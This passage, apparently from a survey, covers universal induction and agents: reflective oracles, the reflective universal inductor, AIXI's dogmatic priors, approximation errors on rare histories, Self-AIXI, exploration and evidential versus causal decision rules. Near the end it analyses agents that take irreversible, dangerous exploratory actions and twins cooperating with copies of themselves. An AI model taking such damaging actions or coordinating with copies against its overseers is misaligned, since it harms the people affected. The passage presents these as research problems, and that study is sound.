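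All these results concern forecasts that the predictor makes as the data arrive. Another of Kusum's theorems shows that dominance constrains its other forecasts little. She constructs a predictor whose forecasts contain enough information to reconstruct every hypothesis in the class. It stores this information in the forecasts it makes right after the first 0 in a sequence, following records such as 10, 110 and 1110. After each of these records, it forecasts a 1 with probability 1/3 + p/3, where p is a probability taken from some hypothesis in the class.

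Any sequence has at most one first 0, so at most one forecast along it is altered. The new predictor therefore gives every string at least a third of the probability the old one did, and still dominates the whole class. Yet after a thousand 1s and a 0, its next forecast may be unrelated to the data so far. A forecaster who only sees 1s would never notice the difference. It is an open question whether the original mixture also allows every hypothesis to be reconstructed.

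### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues object to the arbitrary values that a reflective oracle gives to programs that never answer. Their alternative, the reflective universal inductor (RUI), leaves these programs' missing probability out. Its oracle does not answer questions about individual programs. A query consists of a bit b, a fraction p and a record h, and asks whether

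ρ(b | h) > p,

where ρ is a universal mixture over programs that may query this same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the mixture's probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. A program that stops writing contributes nothing to longer records, as in Solomonoff's mixture.

A program can again find ρ(b | h) by binary search, and it can estimate the probability of any longer continuation by asking about one bit at a time. An agent that predicts with ρ can thus run inside a program that contributes to ρ. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an oracle of this kind exists for every universal prior that a computer can approximate from below. In every world that such a program can generate, the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Meulemans and colleagues leave open whether a given prior allows only one RUI.

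This existence theorem applies to programs that query the oracle in a restricted way. For each bit of output, a program goes through three phases:

1. It computes a number N without querying the oracle.
2. It continues its computation and makes at most N queries.
3. It writes the bit.

A program can set a new N for every bit, and N can be arbitrarily large. The program may run for any length of time between queries, or get stuck and never write the bit. A computer must be able to check from a program's text that the program follows the three phases, so that the computer can list all permitted programs.

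### Why the number of queries needs a limit

Without a limit on queries, the existence theorem would be false. A counterexample is a prior that gives nine tenths of its weight to a single program, L, and divides the rest among all the others. L repeatedly queries the oracle about whether the mixture gives a first bit of 1 a probability above 1/2, and it outputs a 1 as soon as the answer is no.

If the oracle has any chance of answering no, L eventually gets that answer with probability 1 and writes a 1. The mixture then assigns a probability of at least 0.9 to a 1, so the oracle should always answer yes. But if the oracle always answers yes, L never writes anything. The mixture then assigns a probability of at most 0.1 to a 1, so the oracle should always answer no. Unlike with the liar program, a random answer does not help here, because L can repeat its question until it gets a no.

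Now limit L to N queries, and let it run forever without writing if every answer is yes. If a is the chance of a yes, L writes a 1 with probability 1 − a^N. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all the other programs start with a 0. The oracle may answer at random if

0.9 × (1 − a^N) = 1/2,

which makes a^N equal to 4/9. With one query, a is 4/9. With ten it is about 0.92, and with a thousand about 0.9992. Every finite limit has a consistent answer. As N grows, a approaches 1, but at exactly 1 the program writes nothing and the balance fails.

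With unlimited queries, the probability that L writes a 1 jumps from 0 to 1 when a falls from 1 to 0.999999. This is a problem because a fixed-point argument like the one for reflective oracles requires small changes in the oracle's answers to have only small effects on the mixture. Limiting the number of queries ensures this. Once the program's random bits are given, only finitely many queries can affect its first few bits of output, so the probability of that output is a polynomial in the probabilities of the answers and changes gradually with them. This remains true after averaging over the random bits and the programs, and after dividing by the probability of the record, which is never 0 because some program prints that record without querying the oracle. The same fixed-point theorem then yields a consistent oracle.

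The program also has to compute its query limit N before it makes any queries. If it could use queries to choose N, it could repeat a query until the oracle returned no and only then set N, which would bring back the original problem.

Reflective oracles do not need such a limit because they can complete a program's output probabilities arbitrarily, which Meulemans and colleagues want to avoid. Suppose a program repeatedly asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, and outputs 1 when the answer is no. As before, any chance of a no makes the output certain, so a reflective oracle must always answer yes, and the program never outputs anything. This is consistent because the oracle can assign any completed probability of at least 1/2 to the output 1, even though the program never produces it.

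### Weight, planning and shared priors

| | Reflective oracle | RUI oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a query | the output of any program | the mixture's next bit |
| Queries for each bit | no limit | at most N, computed beforehand |
| Probability lost when programs stop answering | goes to 0 and 1 in any proportion | stays out of the mixture |
| Planning | exact, with no fixed horizon | approximate, with a finite horizon at each step |
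| Priors | may differ between users | the same for all users |

A mixture of two equally weighted programs shows how the choice of oracle affects weight. One program prints 1s forever, and the other prints a single 1 and then loops without printing anything more. With a RUI oracle, the second program has no weight left after two 1s. A reflective oracle can complete the second program's output so that it predicts a thousand 1s and then 0s. The second program then keeps half the weight for a thousand days, and the forecaster gives an even chance to a change on day 1,001, even though neither program specifies that day.

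Meulemans and colleagues note that if the true world is computable, the mixture still converges after completion and the loss bound still holds. In the example, the bound is one bit, which is the loss a wrong completion would cause on day 1,001. But these guarantees offer no protection in a case that never comes up, where the completed program keeps its weight permanently.

The range of possible reflective oracles is also very wide. Wyeth and colleagues show that for any measure, even an incomputable one, some reflective oracle completes a given non-halting program into that measure. A short program that does nothing can therefore represent an infinitely complicated hypothesis. The invariance theorem has no counterpart here, because two reflective oracles may give mixtures whose probabilities for the same record differ by a factor that grows without limit. The RUI seems better suited to studying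 the weight of untested hypotheses, because it still ties a hypothesis's weight to the length of a program that actually produces it.

The reflective oracle is better for planning because one query can concern a program that itself makes any number of queries. An agent can therefore ask about the result of an endless calculation, such as the total value of an action over an unlimited future. An agent with a RUI oracle has to do the calculation itself and fix the number of queries beforehand. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, looking five steps ahead involves 1,024 continuations, and the agent can work out in advance how many queries it needs to find their probabilities to a chosen precision. But no finite number of queries would cover an endless future, or always determine which of two nearly equal actions is better.

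The agent can choose a new N at each step, though, so it can plan further ahead with smaller errors as time passes. At step t, for instance, it could plan t steps ahead with an error of at most 1/t. The horizon needs to keep growing because a planner with a fixed horizon ignores everything beyond it.

The property in the last row of the table restricts which agents can meet. A RUI oracle answers questions about a mixture with one prior, so all the agents that rely on it start with the same odds between untested hypotheses. It cannot serve both a forecaster whose prior favours green emeralds and one whose prior favours grue. A reflective oracle can serve both, because each forecaster can ask about a different program.

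Both forecasters must still consult the same reflective oracle and so share its arbitrary choices about programs that never answer. Wyeth and colleagues find this requirement hard to justify as a description of people, but suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for an agent that predicts its own behaviour. It seriously limits the solution to the grain of truth problem, since two strangers who need to predict each other have no obvious way to agree on an oracle beforehand.

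## Predictions about actions never taken

An oracle can give an agent all of the mixture's forecasts, but the agent sees the results of only one course of action. For any other course, it has to rely on forecasts that observations may never correct.

The standard setting for studying such forecasts is Hutter's agent AIXI, which uses a universal mixture over environments. Each environment is a program that reads the agent's actions and returns percepts, each containing an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Write ν(e ‖ a) for the probability that the environment ν returns the percepts e if the agent takes the actions a. The mixture is

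ξ(e ‖ a) = the sum of w(ν) ν(e ‖ a) over all environments ν.

The double bar marks the actions as inputs that no hypothesis has to predict, so the weights change only when a percept arrives. An agent that treats its own action as evidence would also update the weights when it chooses an action.

AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward under ξ, assuming that it will keep choosing in this way. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on have the value

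(1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …),

so a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1.

Leike and Hutter (2015) state in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability 1. Its estimates for actions it does not take are generally not guaranteed to converge.

### One rule or two

An agent can still learn something about an action it hasn't tried if a single program predicts the results of both that action and one it has tried. For example, suppose there are two buttons, A and B, each of which either always pays a coin or never does. The program lengths are again invented.

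| Program | Length | Share at the start | Share after A pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule: every button pays | 10 bits | 8/20 | 8/10 |
| One rule: no button pays | 10 bits | 8/20 | 0 |
| Separate rules: A pays, B pays | 13 bits | 1/20 | 1/10 |
| Separate rules: A pays, B does not | 13 bits | 1/20 | 1/10 |
| Separate rules: A does not pay, B does | 13 bits | 1/20 | 0 |
| Separate rules: neither pays | 13 bits | 1/20 | 0 |

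The probability that B pays starts at 1/2. One press of A raises it to 9/10, because the result eliminates the single-rule program in which no button pays. If the mixture contained only the four programs with separate rules, the same press would leave the probability at 1/2.

Further presses of A do not change either figure. If B pays nothing, an agent that only presses A will keep assigning a 90% probability to B paying. In this example the agent has no reason to check, since B cannot pay more than A.

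### When a test is worth its price

AIXI does test an action if the expected benefit is large enough. Suppose A pays half a coin at every press, while B pays a whole coin at every press with probability p and otherwise nothing. With γ = 0.9, pressing A forever has a value of 0.5. Pressing B once and then keeping the better button has a value of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.45,

because a failed test costs one step and the agent then returns to A. This exceeds 0.5 if p is above 1/11. With γ = 0.99, the threshold falls to 1/101, so a more patient agent is willing to test less promising buttons.

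If failure is permanent, a more patient agent has no more reason to try B. If B either pays a whole coin forever or disables both buttons, the agent should press B only if p is above 1/2, whatever the value of γ.

If the agent's estimate of p is too high, it presses B and discovers the error, but if the estimate is below the threshold, it avoids B, so an underestimate can last forever.

### A prior that rules out every departure

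Leike and Hutter take this to its extreme. They choose any computable policy π, such as "always press A", and define an environment ν that gives the same percepts as the mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure, the reward is 0 forever, which they call hell. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. It contains every hypothesis that ξ contains, so it is also universal, and some reference machine has it as its prior.

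As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability, so their odds stay at 1 to ε. With ε = 0.01, ν keeps about 99% of the weight, and the expected value of any departure from π is at most 0.01/1.01, or slightly less than 0.01. AIXI therefore follows π if the original mixture's expected value for π is above 0.01.

In the button example, A pays half a coin, so the agent presses A forever, even if B would have paid twice as much. Its forecasts for A become perfect. All the guarantees about prediction along its path hold, but none gives it a reason to press B. It would stop pressing A only if it came to expect almost nothing from A.

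Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It can make AIXI worse than random guessing even at sequence prediction. If each correct bit earns a reward of 1 and the policy π gets only every third bit right, AIXI keeps following π and earns 1/3 per bit on average, while random guessing would earn 1/2. More generally, for any computable policy and any margin, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's reward in every environment is within that margin of the policy's. The invariance theorem therefore has no counterpart for AIXI's rewards.

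Two older arguments also give little reason to consider AIXI optimal. The first is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, because whenever another policy acts differently, some environment rewards the original policy's action and punishes the other's. The second argument uses Legg-Hutter intelligence, a policy's expected reward across all environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score, but only if the test uses AIXI's own reference machine. On another machine, its score can be close to the minimum.

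Dogmatic priors are hard to exclude by requiring short interpreters. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs an interpreter of only 7 bits to run the programs of an ordinary one. The interpreter in the other direction must describe π and ε, which takes few bits for a policy like "always press A". A second construction, the indifference prior, looks easier to exclude because its interpreter takes m bits. It makes all actions seem equally good to an agent with a lifetime of m steps by combining them with m random bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the dogmatic prior to classes that do not contain their own mixture, by giving each environment a heavily weighted copy that differs only in sending the agent to hell if it departs from π.

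On an ordinary machine, a program in which departures lead to hell is probably about as long as one in which they lead to permanent maximum reward. The two possibilities should then roughly cancel, so a typical prior is unlikely to be dogmatic about everything. But an agent can miss a better button even without a threat of hell. In the earlier example, an estimate of p slightly below 1/11 was enough.

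### Approximations and rare histories

Even with a sensible prior, a usable agent can only approximate the mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, examine how much accuracy is lost when nobody acts. They assume that the approximation's expected loss exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits, on data drawn from the mixture itself. In an environment μ, the expected sum of its squared errors is then at most about

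1.1 × (K(μ) + η × 2^(K(μ))).

The exact mixture has only the first kind of term. For a 20-bit environment, its total is at most about 14. With η = 0.01, the second term allows the approximation's total to exceed 10,000.

Li and Teng show that some approximations do perform this badly. For example, an environment might always begin with a string to which the mixture gives a probability of about one in a million, and the approximation might then give 0 and 1 equal probabilities for each of the next 10,000 symbols. Each of these forecasts adds at most one bit of loss, but the string is so rare under the mixture that the expected loss over all the data is only about 0.01 bits. In this environment, however, the string always appears, so the approximation always makes the bad forecasts. The extra error, averaged over environments according to their prior weights, is still at most a constant multiple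 of η.

Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, adds actions and a fixed number of steps per episode. A predictor approximates the mixture to within η bits on episodes in which a training policy chooses the actions. An agent then uses the predictor while following a different policy. Let κ be the largest factor by which the agent's policy is more likely than the training policy to reach any particular history and action. If the agent always presses a button that the training policy pressed one time in a hundred, κ is at least 100. Suwandi's upper bound on the expected sum of squared errors is

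2 ln 2 × (K(μ) + κ × η × 2^(K(μ))).

The two kinds of rarity can thus multiply. Suwandi proves that they sometimes must, using one fixed universal mixture and a single pair of policies for each κ:

1. Both policies press button s until the percepts complete a string from a fixed list, on which no string is the beginning of another.
2. The agent's policy then presses button r forever. The training policy does so only with probability 1/κ, and otherwise keeps pressing s.
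3. The environment μ outputs a string from the list that has no short description, followed by 0s forever. The mixture gives this string a probability of about 2^(−K(μ)).
4. The approximation copies the mixture everywhere except after this string and a press of r, where it gives 0 and 1 equal probabilities for N steps.

Training reaches those steps with probability only about 2^(−K(μ))/κ, so a budget of η bits allows N to be about κη × 2^(K(μ)). The agent in μ is certain to reach all of those steps. If K(μ) = 20 bits, η = 0.01 and κ = 100, N is about a million, ignoring constants. The construction works for infinitely many environments, but only if the episodes are long enough to contain all the errors.

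The exact mixture does not make these errors. The factor 2^K comes from the approximation. The theorem shows that a predictor with a small average error can still make such errors, but it does not show that any training method would produce such a predictor. Requiring the predictor to be computable does not remove the problem, because for each environment and episode length a finite table of probabilities can make nearly the same errors.

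The penalties multiply in full only when the history has already identified the environment. If all environments assign the same probability to everything the agent sees before each forecast, the factor 2^K disappears, leaving only κ.

Planning makes errors on rare branches more harmful, because a planner looks for the highest forecast, which may be an overestimate. In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent chooses a sequence of L actions, each 0 or 1. Every sequence has an expected reward of 1/2, except the all-0s sequence, which has an expected reward of 1/4. The predictor forecasts 3/4 for that sequence and is right about all the others. If training picks actions at random and L is 20, the predictor's expected excess loss is less than a millionth of a bit. The planner still chooses the all-0s sequence, so its expected reward is 1/4 instead of 1/2.

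A predictor that forecasts perfectly along the training path can also be too pessimistic about untried actions. In another example, a safe action has an expected reward of 1/2 and an untried action has an expected reward of 9/10. A predictor trained only on the safe action has no excess loss even if it predicts an expected reward of 1/10 for the untried one, and an agent that plans with this predictor will always choose the safe action.

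### An agent that expects itself to go wrong

Some agents also need to predict their own untried actions. Catt, Grau and colleagues (2023) introduced one such agent, Self-AIXI, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. It has a mixture over environments and a mixture over policies, which predicts its future actions from its past ones. At each step, it estimates the value of each available action, assuming that it will afterwards behave as the policy mixture predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It therefore plans only one step ahead, as *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that human planning is arguably similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

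Catt and colleagues' proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI relied on a condition about predictions for actions the agent does not take. They conjectured that this condition would hold for every reasonable class of hypotheses. In Theorem 5.33, Meulemans and colleagues refute the conjecture by constructing a universal prior under which Self-AIXI never reaches the best policy, even though the mixture contains a grain of truth.

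Their counterexample has two buttons, "up" and "down". The following numbers fit its conditions for γ = 0.9:

- "Up" pays 0.85 at every press, as long as the agent has never pressed "down".
- The first "down" pays nothing, and each further "down" in a row pays 1.
- An "up" straight after a "down" pays nothing.

Pressing "down" forever is worth 0.9, while pressing "up" forever is worth only 0.85. But under the prior, the self-model assigns probability close to 1 to the next action being "up", even after a "down". Self-AIXI therefore expects no reward from a "down" now or at the next step. Even if every later step gave a reward of 1, the total would be only 0.81, which is less than the 0.85 from always pressing "up". The agent therefore presses "up", as its self-model predicts, and the same calculation gives the same result at every later step.

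The agent's beliefs about the buttons are almost exactly right throughout. Its self-model is also right about everything the agent actually does, but wrong about what the agent would do after pressing "down", which it never does. Planning slightly further ahead would solve this example, but Meulemans and colleagues construct a similar game for every fixed number of steps k. In that game, "down" gives a reward only after k presses without one, and the agent expects to give up just before the rewards start.

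The reference machine has to give very short codes to programs that combine this environment with the policy "always up". For almost every other program, it also has to give a shorter code to a second program that behaves in the same way until it has pressed "down" k times in a row and then returns to "up". The second requirement is necessary because "always up" is inconsistent with a history that contains a "down", so the remaining programs determine what the self-model predicts there.

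The theorem holds with any oracle, and also for agents that use a single mixture over whole universes, each combining a policy with an environment. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the failure disappears if the planning horizon grows without limit while planning errors shrink to zero. Such agents converge to best responses to their own beliefs. But those beliefs may still be dogmatic about the environment, so a longer horizon does not remove the need for testing.

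### Exploration and its cost

An agent can make itself try other actions. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, add random actions to Self-AIXI at a constant rate. They prove that in every environment in the agent's class, its value eventually stays within a small margin of the best possible value. The proof assumes a grain of truth but places no condition on forecasts off the path. In the up/down example, one random "down" could be enough to start the correction. A second "down" would then give a reward of 1 at once, so the agent would choose it, giving the self-model its first evidence that the agent can persist.

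The proof works because random actions give every alternative course some probability. If an agent with two actions chooses at random one time in ten, each action has a probability of at least 1/20 at every step. Any sequence of five actions has a probability of at least 1 in 3.2 million, so an error in the forecast for that sequence will eventually show up, though it may take a very long time. The agent has to keep making random choices, so its value only comes close to the best one. Some randomness is unavoidable because, as Kim and Lee recall, for any margin below 1/4, every deterministic policy, including AIXI, fails to stay within that margin of the best value in some environment.

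Thompson sampling explores more selectively. The agent draws one environment at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. If an action is best in environments with 5% of the weight, the agent tries it in about one draw in twenty. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred comes from the original mixture, so the agent would eventually press B and discover that hell does not follow. Suwandi reports that Jan Leike and co-authors proved in 2016 that a version of Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal on average in general environments. They also showed that its total shortfall grows more slowly than time, but only if the agent can recover from its mistakes and the discounting is suitable.

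The main difficulty with all these methods is that some actions can't be undone. The button described earlier either pays a whole coin forever or disables everything. If the good case has a probability of 5%, AIXI correctly leaves the button alone. A Thompson sampler presses it on one draw in twenty, and its weights don't change while it presses only A, so after a hundred draws the probability that it has pressed the button is more than 99%. An agent that chooses at random one time in ten reaches the same probability after a hundred steps.

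This is not a failure under the optimality theorems, which compare the agent with the best policy available from its current history. After a disaster, no policy gets any reward, so an agent that has disabled both buttons is optimal from then on. Leike and Hutter make this objection to BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed in 2013 to add periods of exploration to AIXI's policy. Its average shortfall tends to 0 on every reference machine, but to achieve this it must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good criterion of optimality would be.

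These guarantees therefore suit environments in which every mistake is temporary. Where some mistakes are permanent, an agent needs to learn about dangerous actions from a source other than its own trials, such as a mentor. Suwandi discusses Golden Handcuffs, a proposal by Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen for a pessimistic agent that explores with a mentor's guidance and gives the mentor control when the best value it can expect falls too low. The agent's safety then depends on recognising when to hand over, which is harder with an approximate mixture. If the training policy reaches a history one time in a thousand, the approximation's expected excess loss from that point on can be a thousand times the average for a whole episode.

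A planner that hands over to its mentor at the right moments can still fail. In Suwandi's last example, two environments are equally likely. One gives a reward of 1 for the first of two actions and 0 for the second, and the other does the reverse. The exact mixture values both actions at 1/2, and its planner breaks the tie by taking the first. A planner using an approximation that overestimates the second action's value by a tiny amount takes the second. Neither planner calls the mentor, because both calculate an expected reward of about 1/2. In the first environment, the exact planner always gets the reward and the approximate one never does.

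## Choosing by the mixture when one's own action is evidence

AIXI's hypotheses predict percepts and take the agent's actions as given. A mixture over universes also predicts the actions, so an agent that uses one can learn from its own choices. If the universes in which the agent presses A tend to differ in other ways from those in which it presses B, pressing A is evidence about those other differences. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent should count such evidence while it is still deciding.

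### Two forecasts for one action

Let λ be a universe, h the history so far, a an action under consideration, and e a percept that might follow. Each universe assigns probability λ(a | h) to the action and λ(e | ha) to the percept after it.

The evidential rule treats the action like any other observation. It first updates the weights on a, and then averages the universes' forecasts:

new w(λ) = w(λ) λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

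ρ(e | ha) = the sum of new w(λ) × λ(e | ha) over all universes λ,

where ρ is the mixture. The causal rule treats the action as an intervention, meaning something set from outside the universe. It skips the first step, so only percepts ever change the weights:

ρ(e | h, do(a)) = the sum of w(λ) × λ(e | ha) over all universes λ.

In 2015, Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter extended both rules from single choices to sequences of choices. Meulemans and colleagues build on that work and adopt the evidential rule, both because it allows new forms of cooperation and because current machine-learning models estimate ordinary conditional probabilities and do not easily support interventions.

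The two rules can disagree only if the prior is coupled, meaning that the agent's policy is evidence about its environment. Under a decoupled prior, updating on an action changes only what the agent believes about its own policy. A universal mixture is coupled because a program in which two agents run the same code needs only one copy of that code.

### The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

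Let q be the probability that the other player's move matches the agent's. The expected reward is 2q for cooperating and q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q for defecting, so cooperating is better if q is above 0.75. The expected rewards for cooperating and defecting are 1.6 and 1.4 at q = 0.8, and 1 and 2 at q = 0.5.

The value of q depends on how likely the players are to share code. If they share it with probability s, and the other player otherwise flips a coin, then

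q = s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2,

so q exceeds 0.75 when s exceeds one half. Take s = 0.6, and suppose that the mixture initially gives the agent's own two moves equal probabilities. There are four kinds of universe:

| Agent's move | Other player's move | Agent's reward | Weight | Weight after updating on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| cooperate | defect | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
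| defect | cooperate | 3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| defect | defect | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

The evidential rule uses the last column for cooperation, which gives an expected reward of 1.6. The same update on defection gives 1.4, so the evidential agent cooperates. The causal rule keeps the original weights. The other player cooperates in universes with a total weight of 0.5, whatever the agent does, so the expected reward is 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, and the causal agent defects.

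The threshold of one half does not depend on the coin. Cooperating yields one more than defecting if the players share code, and one less if the other player's move is independent, however likely that player is to cooperate. The evidential agent therefore cooperates whenever it thinks shared code is more likely than not.

An agent can also learn that the other player is a copy. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, two agents with the same prior play the game repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each gives probability α to the hypothesis that the other runs the same policy, and probability 1 − α to the hypothesis that the other's policy is drawn independently from the same prior over policies.

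Suppose both defect for k rounds, and let m be the prior probability that a policy defects throughout those rounds. The copy hypothesis requires one draw of such a policy, and the alternative requires two. The odds that the other player is a copy are therefore α to (1 − α)m. With α = 0.3 and invented values of m, the game goes like this:

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Probability of a copy | Next move |
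|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 | defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.59 | cooperate |

Both agents cooperate from the third round on. If m never fell below 0.5, the probability of a copy would never exceed 0.46, and both would defect forever.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for short programs favours a large α, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This argument is good when the policies are complicated, but weaker for "always defect", which is so short that writing it twice adds few bits, and such short policies are the ones that keep m high.

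### The causal reply

Causal decision theorists answer that the agent's move does not affect the other player's. If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 3 instead of 2, and if the other player defects, it yields 1 instead of 0, so defecting is better either way. On this view, the evidential agent cooperates because doing so would be good news about its twin, even though it has no effect on what the twin does.

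Evidential decision theorists point out that twins who reason evidentially get 2 each, while twins who reason causally get 1 each. Causal decision theorists reply that the evidential agents were lucky in their opponents, and that either of them would have got 3 by defecting against the same opponent. The two sides disagree about whether that comparison makes sense when the opponent is an exact copy.

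*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) gives a different argument for the causal rule. Ortega builds an agent from a universal mixture over programs that produce both actions and percepts, and updates the weights only on percepts. The agent chooses each action with the probability that the mixture currently gives it, rather than maximising reward, and so continues patterns of behaviour it has observed. Such an agent would go badly wrong if it learned from its own actions.

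Suppose one of two buttons is good, and each is equally likely to be. The agent is imitating an expert who presses the good button nine times in ten. The agent presses the left button. If it treats its own press as evidence, its probability that the left button is good rises to 0.9. After a second press of the left button, the probability is almost 0.99, although the agent has not yet seen the result of either press. With the causal rule, the probability stays at 0.5 until a percept arrives.

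An agent that maximises reward by the evidential rule has a related problem. Before it presses anything, it gives each button a 90% chance of being good if pressed, because it would take either choice as evidence that it chooses well. If the choice is a guess, it finds the good button half the time. Feedback over many rounds would correct the mistake, but in a single round the agent acts on a connection between its choice and the good button that does not exist. Because the connection in the twin game is real, how well the evidential rule works depends on whether the prior is right about how the agent's actions relate to the rest of the universe.

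Ignoring the evidence in one's own actions also adds little to forecasting loss. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter describe a causal mixture that uses the percept forecasts of all universes but, like Ortega's, updates their weights only on percepts. For every sequence of actions, this mixture dominates the evidential one. The evidential mixture is itself a universe on the list, so by the usual loss bound the causal mixture's loss on the percepts exceeds the evidential mixture's by at most a fixed number of bits. This bound is reassuring for an agent that makes many forecasts, but it doesn't help in a single round against a twin, where the two rules recommend opposite moves.

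Even a causal agent may cooperate with its twin. Meulemans and colleagues consider the hypothesis that the environment copies the agent's move. Against a real twin the two moves always match, so this hypothesis never loses weight relative to the true one. An agent that gives it enough weight cooperates because it falsely believes that this causes the other player to cooperate. They find a high weight for this hypothesis harder to justify than a high weight for shared code. But in a mixture over programs that read the agent's actions, a program that returns the latest action is among the shortest and so gets a high weight, which means AIXI might cooperate with a copy of itself.

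### The action the agent will not take

The evidential rule divides by ρ(a | h), so it gives no forecast for an action with probability 0. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the mixture gives positive probability to every finite history and to every action after it. A mixture meets this condition if it includes one universe in which everything happens at random. A universal mixture meets it because every finite string has a program that prints it.

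The condition ensures that a forecast exists, but the forecast may still be absurd. Once an agent predicts itself well, it assigns a tiny probability to any action it will not take. Its forecast for such an action comes entirely from the few programs in which it does take that action, and those programs may be odd in other ways.

The five-and-ten problem shows what can go wrong. An agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and wants as much money as possible. Suppose it has somehow become almost certain that it will take the five. The weights are invented:

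| Universe | Weight | Money from taking the ten |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the five | almost 1 | $10 |
| A serious fault makes the agent take the ten and also lose the money | 2^(−20) | $0 |
| A harmless slip makes the agent take the ten | 2^(−30) | $10 |

Updating on "take the ten" eliminates the first universe. Among the remaining universes, the serious fault is 1,024 times as likely as the harmless slip, so taking the ten has an expected value of about one cent. The agent takes the five, as its self-model predicted, so it never gets evidence against its forecast of what taking the ten would yield.

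The causal rule keeps the first universe and values the ten at almost exactly $10. This requires every universe to determine what would follow an action that never occurs in it. A program that just prints one fixed history of actions and percepts does not. Ortega admits only hypotheses that give probabilities for the next symbol after every possible string, and a computer must be able to approximate those probabilities from below. This class is smaller than the full list of semimeasures. Even then, the relative weights of programs that disagree only about the ten come from the prior. The evidential forecast depends on the weights of the programs in which the agent takes the ten, while the causal forecast depends on how the other programs would respond if it did. As long as the agent avoids the ten, no observation tests either forecast.

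The original version of the problem concerns agents that reason by proof. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes an agent that knows its own code and searches for proofs about what each action would bring. It takes the five if it proves that the five brings more than the ten, and otherwise takes the ten by default. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0". Given enough time to search, the agent takes the five:

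1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent can prove this.
4. Löb's theorem states that if one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then one can prove P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P.

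Demski and Garrabrant call such a forecast a spurious counterfactual. They also explain why a little uncertainty about one's own action often does not help. An agent might be confident that it always goes left, and believe that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would then expect many other things to go wrong if it went right. If the agent goes left only because of this expectation, it has made a mistake.

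Deliberate exploration is a better remedy. If the agent randomly takes the ten one time in a thousand, and the serious fault occurs about one time in a million, the evidential value of the ten rises to about $9.99.

But exploration can destroy cooperation between twins. Suppose two evidential twins are almost certain that both intend to cooperate, and each independently defects at random once in a thousand rounds. A defection is almost always random, so it is no evidence that the other twin will defect. Each twin expects nearly 3 from defecting and only about 2 from cooperating, so it stops cooperating. Twins that explored in the same rounds would avoid this, but they would need a shared source of random numbers.

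### Equilibria with untested beliefs

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best reply to the policies that the others actually follow. Mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is never a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues define a weaker concept, the subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best by the evidential rule under the agent's own mixture, and that mixture gives every history its true probability.

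Mutual cooperation can meet both conditions, but the agents are then certain of it, so defection has probability 0 and the evidential rule gives no forecast for it. Meulemans and colleagues get one by taking a limit of mixtures that each leave some uncertainty. In their example, mutual defection has a small probability ε, mutual cooperation has the rest, and ε shrinks to 0. At every stage, the agent's defecting implies that the other player defects too, so defecting is worth 1 and the agent cooperates.

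A different limit gives the opposite result. If the probability ε is assigned to the case in which only the agent defects, a defection implies that the other player still cooperates. Defecting is then worth 3, so cooperation is no longer a best reply. Both sequences of mixtures converge to certainty that both players will cooperate, so one cannot tell from the record of play which limit is right.

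The main convergence result covers infinitely repeated games in which every player sees all the moves and knows its own rewards. It requires a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty. Under these conditions, for any ε, there is a finite time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, each agent's forecasts of the rest of the game are within ε of the truth in total variation distance, and each agent plays a best reply to its own mixture.

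This guarantees good forecasts of what the players will do, but not cooperation. In the repeated game between copies, permanent cooperation and permanent defection are both outcomes of this kind, and the prior determines which occurs. The theorem also does not determine what the agents believe about moves that nobody makes.

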